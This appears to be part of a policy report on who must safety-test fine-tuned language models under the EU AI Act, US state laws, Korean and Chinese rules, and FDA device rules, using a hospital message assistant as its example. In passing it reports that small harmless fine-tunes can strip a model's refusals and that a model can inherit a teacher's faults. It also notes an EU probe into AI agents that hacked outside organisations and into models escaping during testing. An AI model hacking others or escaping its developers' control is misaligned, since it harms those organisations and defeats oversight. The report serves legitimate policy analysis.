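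Testing a model for dangerous capabilities requires specialists. If a software company's staff fail to get instructions for a nerve agent from a model, they may have asked badly or failed to recognise a correct answer. Kaur shows how to weigh such a failure. If an expert team would report success 90% of the time against a dangerous model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one, a failure divides the odds that the model is dangerous by nine. If amateurs would report success only 10% of the time against the dangerous model and never against the acceptable one, a failure lowers those odds by just a tenth.

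A team must practise on a model known to have the capability to estimate its success rate. Kaur notes that AI laboratories routinely build such models but rarely report the results. A fine-tuner will seldom have one, so it cannot easily replace the developer's tests of a version without refusals.

### Staff, compute and access

Computing is often a small part of the cost. Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham ran their main fine-tunes on a laptop, where a standard run took about 78 minutes, and spent $39.60 on cloud computing. *VERA-MH* (2026) describes an open-source test in which language models play users at risk of suicide and judge a chatbot's responses. Testing one provider costs about $220, which the hospital's supplier could easily afford. OpenAI's *Red teaming* page directs customers to Promptfoo, another open-source tool, to attack their own applications before release.

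Testing agents, which take actions as well as write, can cost far more. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) puts the cost of one run of GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants, at $7.80 to $2,829. Running it eight times to see whether the agent behaves consistently would cost up to about $22,600. The hospital's supplier avoids most of this expense while its tool only drafts messages, but it would need to run similar tests if the tool began booking appointments or ordering medicines.

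People's time is usually the larger expense. *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (2026) describes a mental-health evaluation in which human assessment was the main cost, taking 218 hours including reviewer training. The hospital's supplier would have 3,540 answers to review if it used 590 prompts and collected three answers to each from each of two models. At a minute per answer, a nurse would need 59 hours to read them all. Reading a tenth would take about six hours but leave the rest to an automated judge.

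Red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, takes longer. *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), from the UK's online safety regulator, Ofcom, estimates the work for an imaginary social media service testing a chatbot for eating-disorder content. The service would need 143 person-days from an AI specialist, a specialist in the harm and ten technologists, and at least four high-end graphics processors. At an assumed $500 a day, the staff would cost $71,500 for a single type of harm. Ofcom expects later exercises to cost less and thinks small firms can do a useful version within their budgets.

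Large developers can spend far more. Ofcom reports that Meta used 350 people to red-team Llama 2, and that 50 outside experts were each paid about $100 an hour to test GPT-4 for 10 to 40 hours. That is $50,000 to $200,000 for the experts alone.

Money does not guarantee good testing, though. Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, cite a study of Microsoft teams adding language models to products, in which only 36.3% had proper evaluation mechanisms. They also interviewed 19 practitioners at organisations ranging from start-ups to Fortune 500 companies. Some relied on "vibe checks", trying the product and judging informally whether it seemed right. Others collected results but couldn't tell whether a failure came from the prompt, the retrieved documents or the model. Most of the interviewees did not fine-tune, which would have added another possible cause.

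The law or a developer's rules can prevent a deployer from running some tests, whatever its budget. British law makes it a crime to create child sexual abuse material, so a firm can't directly test whether a model will produce it. Ofcom also notes that some developers forbid outsiders to red-team their models and may suspend the accounts of those who try. While Fraser and colleagues were running SORRY-Bench on GPT-4o mini, OpenAI warned them that it had flagged their account for political campaigning, almost certainly because of ten questions in the benchmark. They couldn't resolve the matter before their deadline and left those questions out.

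Firms that can't test everything often rely on trust. Participants in an industry meeting described in *S3C2 Summit 2025-09* (2026) found it hard to choose trustworthy models from other companies and often depended on company agreements and internal checks. Even the well-staffed service in Ofcom's example asks the model's developer what weaknesses earlier tests found before writing its own prompts, but the hospital's supplier might get no answer if it asked the same question.

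## Who has to test a fine-tuned model under the EU AI Act?

If the hospital's supplier operates in the European Union, the model's developer may be legally required to answer some of the supplier's questions, because the EU AI Act requires many developers to give information to companies that build on their models. The Act creates fewer duties to test, and fine-tuning a model does not by itself trigger one. Whether anyone has to test the hospital's assistant depends mainly on what the assistant is for.

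The Act has separate rules for models and for AI systems, the products that companies build around models. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) treats fine-tuners as a separate group from model providers, integrators and deployers, but the Act has no such category. A fine-tuner may be the provider of a new model, the provider of a system, both or neither, depending on what it does.

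The rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but those for high-risk systems do not apply yet. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, partly because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were late. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements on 2* (2026), most high-risk rules will now start on 2 December 2027. Those for AI in products with their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, will start on 2 August 2028.

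### What developers must tell the companies downstream

Developers of general-purpose models have to prepare two sets of documents, according to the current legal text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page. The first describes how the developer trained and tested the model and includes the evaluation results. The developer gives it on request to national authorities or to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The second goes to companies that intend to build the model into an AI system. The hospital's supplier is one of these companies, so it has a right to the second set, but that right doesn't cover the evaluation results in the first.

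The second set must give those companies "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and enable them to meet their own legal duties. ai-act-law.eu's *Annex XII Transparency information referred to in Article 53(1), point (b)* lists the minimum contents, which include the model's intended tasks, the acceptable use policy, the release date and the ways the model can interact with other software. The list also includes the architecture, the number of parameters, the licence, the format of inputs and outputs, and the type and origin of the training data.

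Annex XII's minimum list does not include a refusal rate, the questions used in safety tests, or results with and without a filter, so it omits most of the seven facts that would have changed the hospital supplier's tests. The supplier could argue that it cannot understand a model's limitations without knowing that the model drops its warnings in long conversations. That seems a fair reading of the law, but Article 53 also protects trade secrets and confidential business information, and a reluctant developer could cite that protection to withhold the information.

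The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, makes the duty more practical. Its transparency chapter includes a model documentation form that shows whether each item is meant for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream companies. Signatories also promise to answer downstream companies' requests for further information, normally within 14 days, if the companies need it to integrate the model or meet their own obligations. A supplier could use this to ask about a particular weakness, which would probably help it more than another general description. The Code is voluntary, but the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* reports that most of the relevant developers of the most advanced models have signed it.

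The second set of documents is for firms that intend to integrate the model into a system, so some firms in the chain have no clear right to it. A company that only fine-tunes a model and passes on the weights does not clearly meet that condition. A hospital that buys a finished tool does not clearly meet it either, and has to rely on what its supplier passes on.

### The exemption for open models

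The hospital's supplier may have no right to the documents, because it downloaded an open-weight model. Developers do not have to prepare either set if they release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, architecture and information on its use. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most advanced models.

A model with downloadable weights can still fail to qualify for the exemption because of its licence. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) list licence terms that disqualify a model, including a ban on commercial use and a requirement that companies with more than a certain number of users obtain a separate licence. Meta's Llama licences have contained such a requirement for companies with more than 700 million monthly users. On the Commission's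 reading, a small firm that builds on such a model would be entitled to documentation because of a clause that doesn't apply to it, while a firm that chose a model with a more generous licence might be entitled to none.

An exempt developer still has to publish some information about the model's use. The Commission expects this to cover at least the model's inputs and outputs, its capabilities and limitations, and the technical means needed to build it into a system. The developer must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training content. These minimums are useful, but a model card with a general warning about harmful content might satisfy the limitations requirement.

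For models they put on the EU market before 2 August 2025, developers also have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Many fine-tuners still build on these older models.

### Safety tests for the most advanced models

The Act's main duty to test models is in Article 55, which requires the developer of a model that poses systemic risk to evaluate it with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing (red teaming). The developer must also reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft and attack. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it. The Commission can also designate models below that figure.

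These duties continue after release. The European Commission treats everything a developer does to its own model, from the start of the main pretraining run, as part of the same model's lifecycle. A developer that fine-tunes its own model for medicine therefore does not legally create a new model, however much computing it uses. But it must keep the documents up to date and, for a model with systemic risk, continue assessing the risks.

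It is less clear whether the developer must consider what its customers' fine-tuning does to the model. The Commission considers that a developer cannot reasonably foresee how a very large modification by someone else will change the systemic risk. That suggests a developer can be expected to foresee the effects of smaller modifications, although the Commission does not say this explicitly. To do this, a developer could fine-tune the model in a few typical ways and test it again. OpenAI did something similar before it released gpt-oss, when it fine-tuned the model to be harmful.

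Even a thorough evaluation under Article 55 might not help a hospital much. The Commission's examples of systemic risk are large-scale harms: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. Bad advice to one patient, such as telling someone with chest pain to wait until Monday, is not that kind of risk. In addition, the evaluation results go to the AI Office, and Annex XII does not require the developer to share them with customers.

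### When a fine-tuner becomes the provider of a new model

A fine-tuner can take on a developer's duties if it changes a model enough, but the Act does not define how much change is enough. Under the Commission's guidelines, a modifier becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines' "indicative criterion" for such a change is that the modification used more than a third as much computing as the original model's training.

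A fine-tuner that does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it has to use a fixed threshold instead. If the original model poses systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. For any other general-purpose model, it is a third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²², because 10²³ operations is the Commission's rough minimum for calling a model general-purpose.

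The calculation for the hospital's assistant is short. Training takes about six operations per weight for every token, two to run the model and four to work out how to adjust it. The total is therefore

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens. The developer trained 8 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens, so C is 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²), or 7.2 × 10²³. The supplier trained the same weights on 6 million tokens, which gives 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (6 × 10⁶), or about 2.9 × 10¹⁷.

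| | Computing operations | Compared with the fine-tune |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier's fine-tune | 2.9 × 10¹⁷ | 1 |
| Fallback threshold, if the original figure is unknown | 3.3 × 10²² | about 116,000 times as much |
| One third of the original training | 2.4 × 10²³ | about 830,000 times as much |
| The developer's original training | 7.2 × 10²³ | 2.5 million times as much |

The fine-tune uses about 800,000 times too little compute to make the supplier the provider of a new model. The Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30%, and an error of that size would not change the result. Neither would using LoRA, which needs somewhat less compute than full fine-tuning. The supplier has 5,000 patient messages and would need more than four billion to reach the threshold, assuming three passes over messages of 400 tokens each.

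The base model was trained with 7.2 × 10²³ operations, which is above the rough minimum for a general-purpose model but only about one-fourteenth of the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk. Its developer would have had no duty under Article 55 to run safety tests unless the Commission had designated the model as having systemic risk. If the licence also qualified as free and open-source, the developer would not have to give the supplier documentation either.

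For the hospital's base model, the fixed fallback threshold is about seven times lower than the threshold based on the computing the developer actually used. A fine-tuner is therefore more likely to become a provider if the developer doesn't disclose that figure. Annex XII does not require the developer to share it with downstream companies, although a fine-tuner can estimate it if it knows the number of weights and training tokens.

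Under Recital 109 of the Act, a modifier that crosses the threshold has obligations only for the modification itself. It has to document its changes and new training data, apply a copyright policy to that data and publish a summary of it, but it does not have to document the original model again. The Commission had already set the threshold at one third in an earlier working paper. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the final guidelines clarified that the threshold applies only to downstream companies, not to the original developer.

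None of these duties requires the modifier to test the model for safety. A modifier that crosses the threshold has to carry out the tests in Article 55 only if the original model posed systemic risk. In that case, the Commission presumes that the new model does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and comply with Article 55 in full.

Fine-tuning APIs make it harder to tell who modified a model, because the customer supplies the data but someone else keeps the weights. The Commission says in a footnote that control of the weights may matter in deciding this. If the developer runs the service, the fine-tuned version might therefore count as part of the original model's lifecycle, and the developer would have to keep the model's documentation and risk assessment up to date. It is less clear who is responsible when a separate cloud company runs the service and promises not to show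 the developer any customer data, as AWS does.

### A high threshold, and the reasons for it

The amount of compute used in fine-tuning is a poor guide to whether it has changed a model's safety. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, full fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples was enough to break Llama 3.1 8B's refusals. Meta had pretrained that model on about 15 trillion tokens. Even at a generous 1,000 tokens per example, five passes would total 500,000 tokens, about one ten-millionth of the number needed to reach the Commission's threshold.

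More computing did not reliably do more damage, either. After training on 5,000 examples, the model answered slightly fewer harmful requests than it did after 100. Using LoRA on the same 100 examples left its refusals intact, although LoRA takes only somewhat less computing. No threshold based on computing could sensibly separate the two 100-example runs.

The measure also leaves out what a fine-tuned model inherits from other models. If a company trains on a teacher model's answers, the Commission does not count the compute used to train the teacher. Yet research on subliminal learning suggests that a student model can pick up the teacher's faults from quite small amounts of text.

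The Commission based its high threshold on the principle in EU product law that a product becomes a new one only after important changes to its performance, purpose or type. It also expects a modification that uses a third of the original computing to involve enough new data to justify new documents on copyright and training content. It made the threshold relative to the original training so that the rule would treat large and small models alike. In its *General FAQ*, the Commission says it wants to balance regulation with innovation, so that fine-tuners become providers "only in exceptional circumstances".

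The Commission also acknowledges that few modifications may meet the criterion today. It says the test is mainly meant for the future, when companies may use much more computing power to modify models, and that it may change its approach. It chose computing power because companies can estimate it fairly easily, but calls it an imperfect proxy for a model's generality and capabilities.

These are good reasons not to make thousands of small companies write a developer's paperwork, but they do not show that smaller modifications are harmless, and the Commission does not claim that they are. Lowering the threshold would be a clumsy remedy. The Commission would have to cut it by a factor of 800,000 to reach the hospital's supplier, and the rules would then cover almost every company that fine-tunes a model. The supplier would have to describe its 5,000 messages, but it would still not have to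 check what the assistant tells someone who is suicidal.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. Someone could argue in court that a small fine-tune meets the underlying principle because it significantly changed the model's systemic risk, for example by removing its refusals to help with weapons. That argument would be harder to make about a fine-tune that made an assistant's advice on chest pain worse.

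### Testing for changed behaviour instead

In 2025, Philipp Hacker, who studies law, and Matthias Holweg, who studies management, proposed a hybrid test. It keeps a computing threshold but adds what they call consequence scanning, a structured search for risks that the modification might create or increase. The supplier would have to consider what could go wrong when patients use its fine-tune, however small the training run. Hacker and Holweg also wanted developers and modifiers to share the work of testing.

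The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, published a proposal to compare how the original and modified models respond and to treat the modified model as new if the difference is large enough. This would distinguish Guo and colleagues' two runs on 100 examples, which measuring the amount of computing used cannot do. It also fits Khan and colleagues' finding that safety can either improve or worsen.

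A behavioural test has practical drawbacks. A company can calculate how much computation it will use before training starts, but it can compare behaviour only afterwards, so it would learn late in a project that it had become the provider of a new model. The result would also depend on which questions the company asked and in which language. A model fine-tuned in Portuguese might count as new when tested in Portuguese but not in English. A company near the limit could also pass or fail by chance, because of the random variation that Fraser and colleagues measured and the errors that automated judges make.

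Every fine-tuner would have to pay for the comparison, including those that turned out to have changed the model very little. But this is also the proposal's main advantage for safety, because a company would have to test its fine-tuned model to find out whether it was the provider of a new one, which the current rule does not require. Hacker and Holweg's test would be cheaper for small firms if the scanning took only a few hours' thought, but a firm that relied on thought alone could easily miss a change that only measurement would reveal.

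### When the product is high-risk

The hospital's assistant is more likely to need testing under the Act's rules on systems than under its rules on models. A company that builds a system and sells it under its own name is that system's provider, even if the model inside came from someone else. If the system is high-risk, the provider has to test it.

A system can be high-risk because of its use. The Act lists uses such as sorting patients who need emergency care, hiring, exam marking and credit scoring. A system can also be high-risk because it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside body's approval, as some medical software does. An assistant that only drafts replies about appointments would probably be in neither group.

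Whether a system counts as high-risk depends heavily on how its supplier describes it. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 base a system's purpose on its instructions, sales material and technical documents. A provider that presents its system as broadly applicable, without excluding high-risk uses, will have a high-risk system. A supplier that advertised an assistant "for all patient messages" would therefore be taking a legal risk as well as a medical one. The Act makes exceptions for some listed uses, such as purely preparatory tasks, but under the draft a system that makes a specific recommendation goes beyond preparation. Pointing a nurse to the relevant record might qualify for the exception, but drafting advice to wait until Monday probably would not.

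Article 25 covers companies that change or rebrand a system after someone else has put it on the market. The European Commission's *Article 25* page gives three ways in which a deployer or other company can become the provider of a high-risk system:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a system that is already high-risk.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of another system so that the system becomes high-risk.

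The Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the original provider did not plan for in its assessment of the system and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. The definition does not depend on the amount of computing used, so a fine-tune on 5,000 messages could qualify if it made the system less accurate or less robust. Whoever did the fine-tuning could then become the new provider of a high-risk system, even if the training run was 800,000 times too small to count as creating a new model.

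The table applies these rules to four versions of the hospital example, assuming that the high-risk rules already apply.

| What happens | Who is the provider? | Does the Act require tests before use? |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier sells a tool that drafts replies about appointments. | Supplier | No, because the system is not high-risk. |
| The supplier sells a tool that decides which emergency patients staff should see first. | Supplier | Yes, by the supplier. |
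| The supplier rules out emergency triage, but the hospital uses the tool for it. | Hospital | Yes, by the hospital. |
| The hospital fine-tunes the supplier's triage tool on its own records. | Hospital, if the modification is substantial | Yes, by the hospital. |

The provider's tests have to suit the system's purpose. Article 9 requires the provider to test the system before putting it on the market, using metrics and probabilistic thresholds set beforehand. The provider must also consider foreseeable misuse and the effect on vulnerable people. Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. For a triage tool, the provider might decide in advance how often the tool may underrate the urgency of a heart attack, then measure the rate on realistic messages from patients of different ages. The provider also has to document the results, complete a formal assessment that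 the system complies with the law, and monitor the system in use.

These rules require someone to test the fine-tuned product rather than rely on results for the base model. They do not specify which benchmark the provider should use or what failure rate is acceptable, though the late technical standards are supposed to supply some of that detail. A hospital that remains only a deployer has lighter duties, chiefly to follow the instructions, have competent staff oversee the system, monitor it and report problems.

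The 2026 amendments entitle new providers to more information. When a company takes over as provider under Article 25, the original provider of the system must give it enough technical documentation to assess compliance, tell it about known limitations and failure modes, and provide targeted access for testing. This is much closer to what a tester needs than what Annex XII requires. In the table's last case, the hospital could require the supplier to tell it which kinds of message the triage tool handled badly.

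The original provider is exempt from these duties if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. In the third case, the supplier warned against triage, so it would not have to help the hospital, which would then be responsible for testing a system it knew little about. The exemption is understandable, because a supplier should not have to support a use it has forbidden. But a cautious provider may add the warning to every product, whether or not it expects anyone to follow it.

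A separate rule covers companies that supply a model for use in a high-risk system. They and the system's provider must agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not, even if the models are open. In principle, a developer that doesn't have to provide documents under Article 53 may still have to provide some under Article 25 once its model is in a triage tool. It is hard to see how this would work for a model that is free to download, because the developer may never learn that the system's provider exists. The AI Office may publish template contract terms, but companies would not have to use them.

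Timing weakens all of these duties. Nobody has to comply with the high-risk rules until December 2027 at the earliest. Mayer Brown adds that systems already in service by then will be covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, and that how the rules apply to public authorities is unclear. A hospital assistant launched in 2026 could remain outside the rules for years, unless a later fine-tune counted as a significant change.

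### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, require a developer to reduce risks, and restrict or withdraw a model from the market. Fines can reach 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A further regulation, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page, has been in force since 10 August and covers how developers must give the Commission access to models for evaluation and how the Commission may appoint independent experts.

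The European Commission says it prefers to start with technical discussions with developers and may use its formal powers where those are not enough. It moved to formal requests fairly quickly, however. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in the EU, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent the first requests on 24 August, with additional questions on Article 55 for developers of models with systemic risk. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, but she did not name the companies.

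By October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). One question is whether the Act covers a model that escapes while its developer is still testing it. The case concerns the developers' own models, so it gives little indication of how the Commission would treat a customer's fine-tune.

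The most useful new measure for the hospital's supplier allows companies that build on general-purpose models to report developers to the AI Office. If the supplier had asked for the Annex XII information and received nothing, it could complain, but it would have to give reasons. It could not use a complaint to get documents from an exempt open-source developer or to make a developer test for everyday medical errors.

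The AI Office would not usually supervise the supplier's assistant either. It supervises systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and those built into very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most others, and the European Commission warns that enforcement will depend on whether member states have properly designated and resourced those authorities.

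## Who has to test it under other countries' laws and under sector rules?

Outside the EU, few AI laws require anyone to test a fine-tuned model. American state laws mostly cover either the developers of the largest models or the information that sellers give their customers. China does require tests from whoever offers a service to the public. Rules for medical devices and banks have long covered companies that depend on software they didn't write. Those rules make the company that sells or uses the finished product responsible for testing it.

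### The largest models: California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, also known as SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025) lists four duties for certain developers of these models:

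- publish a framework for managing the risks;
- post a report before making a new frontier model available to others;
- send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's emergency office;
- report critical safety incidents.

The heaviest duties apply only to frontier developers with annual revenues above $500 million, which ArentFox Schiff's *California Enacts Comprehensive AI Safety Law* calls "large frontier developers". These companies must follow the frameworks they publish, but they largely choose their own tests.

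A fine-tuner can read the public report without a contract with the developer, which is an advantage over the EU's private documentation. But the report is unlikely to include everyday medical errors, because the law covers catastrophes. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* gives examples such as expert help with biological weapons, $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to dozens of people.

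According to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the computing power counted towards the 10²⁶ threshold includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material modification. A developer therefore can't stay below the threshold by calling its last stage of training "fine-tuning". The statute defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power to train the model. A firm that does a small training run on someone else's frontier model therefore takes on no duties, even though the modified model's total is above 10²⁶.

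The hospital's base model took 7.2 × 10²³ operations to train, about 140 times too few for the law to cover even its developer.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but objected that the bill imposed broad duties without being specific enough. The amendments she signed in March 2026 bring it into line with California's law and put the state's Department of Financial Services in charge of rules and enforcement, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Davis Polk, another law firm, describes two tiers of duties and says the most significant ones apply to large frontier developers.

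*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the law applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state. The law's duties fall on frontier developers, not on companies that only use such a model. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*, written before the final amendments, also concluded that the Act does not regulate deployers as a separate class.

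### What Colorado sellers must tell their customers

Colorado has gone further than California or New York in giving deployers a right to information. In May 2026 it replaced its 2024 AI Act with a narrower law, SB 26-189, which concentrates on transparency and consumer rights, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The new law covers software that materially influences important decisions about people in areas such as employment, housing, lending, insurance and health care. From 1 January 2027, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* requires a developer of such software to give each deployer:

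- its intended uses and known harmful or inappropriate uses;
- the categories of data used to train it, as far as the developer knows them;
- its known limitations and risks, and the circumstances in which nobody should use it;
- instructions for use, monitoring and human review;
- whatever the deployer needs for the notices it must give to people affected by its decisions.

The developer must also notify deployers of any update likely to have a material effect on the software's outputs, including a change to a model's parameters. A deployer would then know when its old test results no longer applied. If the developer withholds information, for example to protect a trade secret, it must tell the deployer that it has done so. The law doesn't require it to describe what is missing, but the deployer can then ask about the gap or test more widely.

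This law requires no testing, which also weakens the duty to disclose. Developers have to disclose only the limitations they know about, so a developer that never tried its product in Spanish has no Spanish failures to report. The 2024 law was more demanding. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* explains that developers would have had to provide summaries of training data and known discrimination risks, and to report such risks to the attorney general and deployers within 90 days of discovering them. The 2024 law also required deployers to complete impact assessments.

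Under the new law, a company that sells covered software is a developer whether or not it fine-tuned the underlying model. Fine-tuning affects who counts as a developer mainly when it changes the software's purpose. A company that turned a general assistant into a tool for ranking job applicants would become a developer. A fine-tune that weakened refusals but left the purpose unchanged would not shift any duties, although the seller might have to announce it as an update.

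The base model developer's duties end if an unrelated company modifies the software in a way that changes its use. The developer also has no duties if someone builds its component into a covered product without the developer's actual knowledge, which will often be the case with a model that anyone can download.

Colorado's law mostly doesn't cover the hospital's message assistant, because it exempts health care providers covered by HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law, and their contractors, except in employment decisions. Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) notes that medical devices overseen by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) are also exempt. If the same supplier fine-tuned a model to rank applicants for nursing jobs, the hospital could demand all five kinds of information about that model, but not about the message assistant,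 which advises patients about chest pain.

Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. Until 2030 the office must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before taking action, according to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary of *Automated Decision-Making Technology*. A lawsuit by xAI has also put enforcement on hold. LawFuel, a legal news site, reports that the hold will last until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, and that xAI doesn't have to file the request until the state has finished its rules. The law could therefore take effect in January before the attorney general can enforce it.

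### Federal override and federal advice

In an executive order of 11 December 2025, President Trump directed agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports. The state laws stand unless a court strikes them down or Congress overrides them. EPIC, a privacy group that has contested each federal attempt since then to limit them, argues that no president or agency can erase them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State* (2026).

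Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law by late October 2026, according to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*. In June, two House members, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, released a draft bill. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that it would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" and would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. A safety group complained that the plan did too little about advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

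That wording threatens California's and New York's laws more clearly than Colorado's, which mainly governs selling and using finished products. The outcome would make little difference to the hospital's supplier, because the state laws at risk don't cover its base model.

The most relevant federal advice is NIST's 2024 profile for generative AI, which is voluntary. Chae and colleagues took the risk categories for their audit from this profile. It recommends reassessing a model's risks after fine-tuning, and also when a company uses another firm's model for a purpose that earlier tests didn't cover. Khan and colleagues reached much the same conclusion from their experiments. The supplier could cite the profile to justify the cost of testing to its managers, but couldn't use it to make the developer share test results.

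### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act has been in force since 22 January 2026. It distinguishes companies that develop AI from companies that use it to offer products and services, and the hospital's supplier could plausibly be both. The Act's safety duties for the most powerful systems start at 10²⁶ operations, as in California. Separate duties apply to "high-impact" AI, which includes some uses in health care. Companies that provide it must manage its risks, arrange human oversight and keep records of what they have done.

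Under the draft decree that the government published in late 2025, a company offering a high-impact product could rely on measures the developer had already taken, as long as it made no major change to the system's functions. Fine-tuning could therefore shift the duty to that company, though it is debatable whether training on 5,000 messages is a major change of function if the model still drafts replies. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

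China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, make whoever offers a service to the public in mainland China responsible for its content, even if another company trained the model. If the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the provider must also carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the regulator.

A technical standard from February 2024 sets pass marks for these assessments. The provider needs at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk. When people review the answers to a sample of 1,000 questions, at least 90% must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5% of questions it should answer. The last limit is sensible because a model could otherwise do well by refusing almost everything. A national standard on the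 same subject took effect in November 2025.

Many of the listed risks concern political and social content. The list also includes unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medical information, but a 90% pass mark would be far too low for advice about chest pain.

A company that fine-tunes a model may have to do the full assessment. Companies can use a lighter registration process if they directly call a model that its developer has already filed, but a company that fine-tunes the model first is offering something different and can't count on that process. Under the 2024 standard, companies building on someone else's model also had to choose one that its developer had filed, so the original model should at least have passed the assessment. However, the Interim Measures don't entitle the fine-tuner to see the results.

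### The hospital's assistant as a medical device

In the United States, the strongest testing duty for the hospital's assistant would come from the FDA if the assistant is a medical device, which depends mainly on its intended use. Federal law does not count administrative support software as a medical device, so a tool that only drafts replies about appointments is not one.

The law also excludes some software that advises health professionals. To qualify, the software must let them independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software. If the assistant drafts "this can wait until Monday" for a nurse to approve but gives no reasons, the nurse has little to review, and the supplier would have a weak claim to the exclusion. If the assistant sends its advice straight to patients, the exclusion doesn't apply, because it covers only advice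 to professionals.

Manufacturers must submit evidence to the FDA before selling most moderate- or high-risk devices. Here the supplier would be the manufacturer, and its evidence would have to be about the finished assistant.

A manufacturer that changes its device generally needs a new FDA submission if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, regardless of how much computing the change took. A small fine-tune could therefore require a new submission even if it is far below the EU's computing threshold for a new model.

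Repeating this process for every round of training would be slow, so the law now allows a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer submits the plan with its original application, describing the changes it expects to make, how it will make and test them, and the risks they could create. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan.

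Suppose the supplier wants to fine-tune its assistant every three months on new patient messages. Its plan could specify:

1. which messages it will use and how it will remove personal details;
2. which messages it will keep out of training for the test;
3. that the new version must answer 300 unseen messages about chest pain without one dangerous reply, which would rule out a failure rate above about 1%;
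4. that nurses will also check replies in Spanish;
5. that the old version will stay in use if the new one fails.

This comes closer than any of the AI laws to a rule about when a fine-tuner must retest. But the plan has to describe specific changes in advance, so it would be hard to write one for moving to an unreleased base model. A supplier whose host retires old models could easily need a new submission.

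The FDA's guidance on off-the-shelf software holds a medical device manufacturer responsible for the device's continued safety, even if the manufacturer knows little about the software and didn't control its development. For riskier devices, the FDA recommends auditing the software developer's methods. It warns that the software may be unsuitable if no audit is possible and serious hazards remain.

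A developer that won't share its secrets with the supplier can send them to the FDA instead, in a confidential master file. The FDA can consider the file alongside the supplier's application without showing it to the supplier. This could work well for a description of training data. But the developer has to cooperate, and one that released its weights for free has little commercial reason to do so. The supplier would still lack the facts it needs to choose its own tests.

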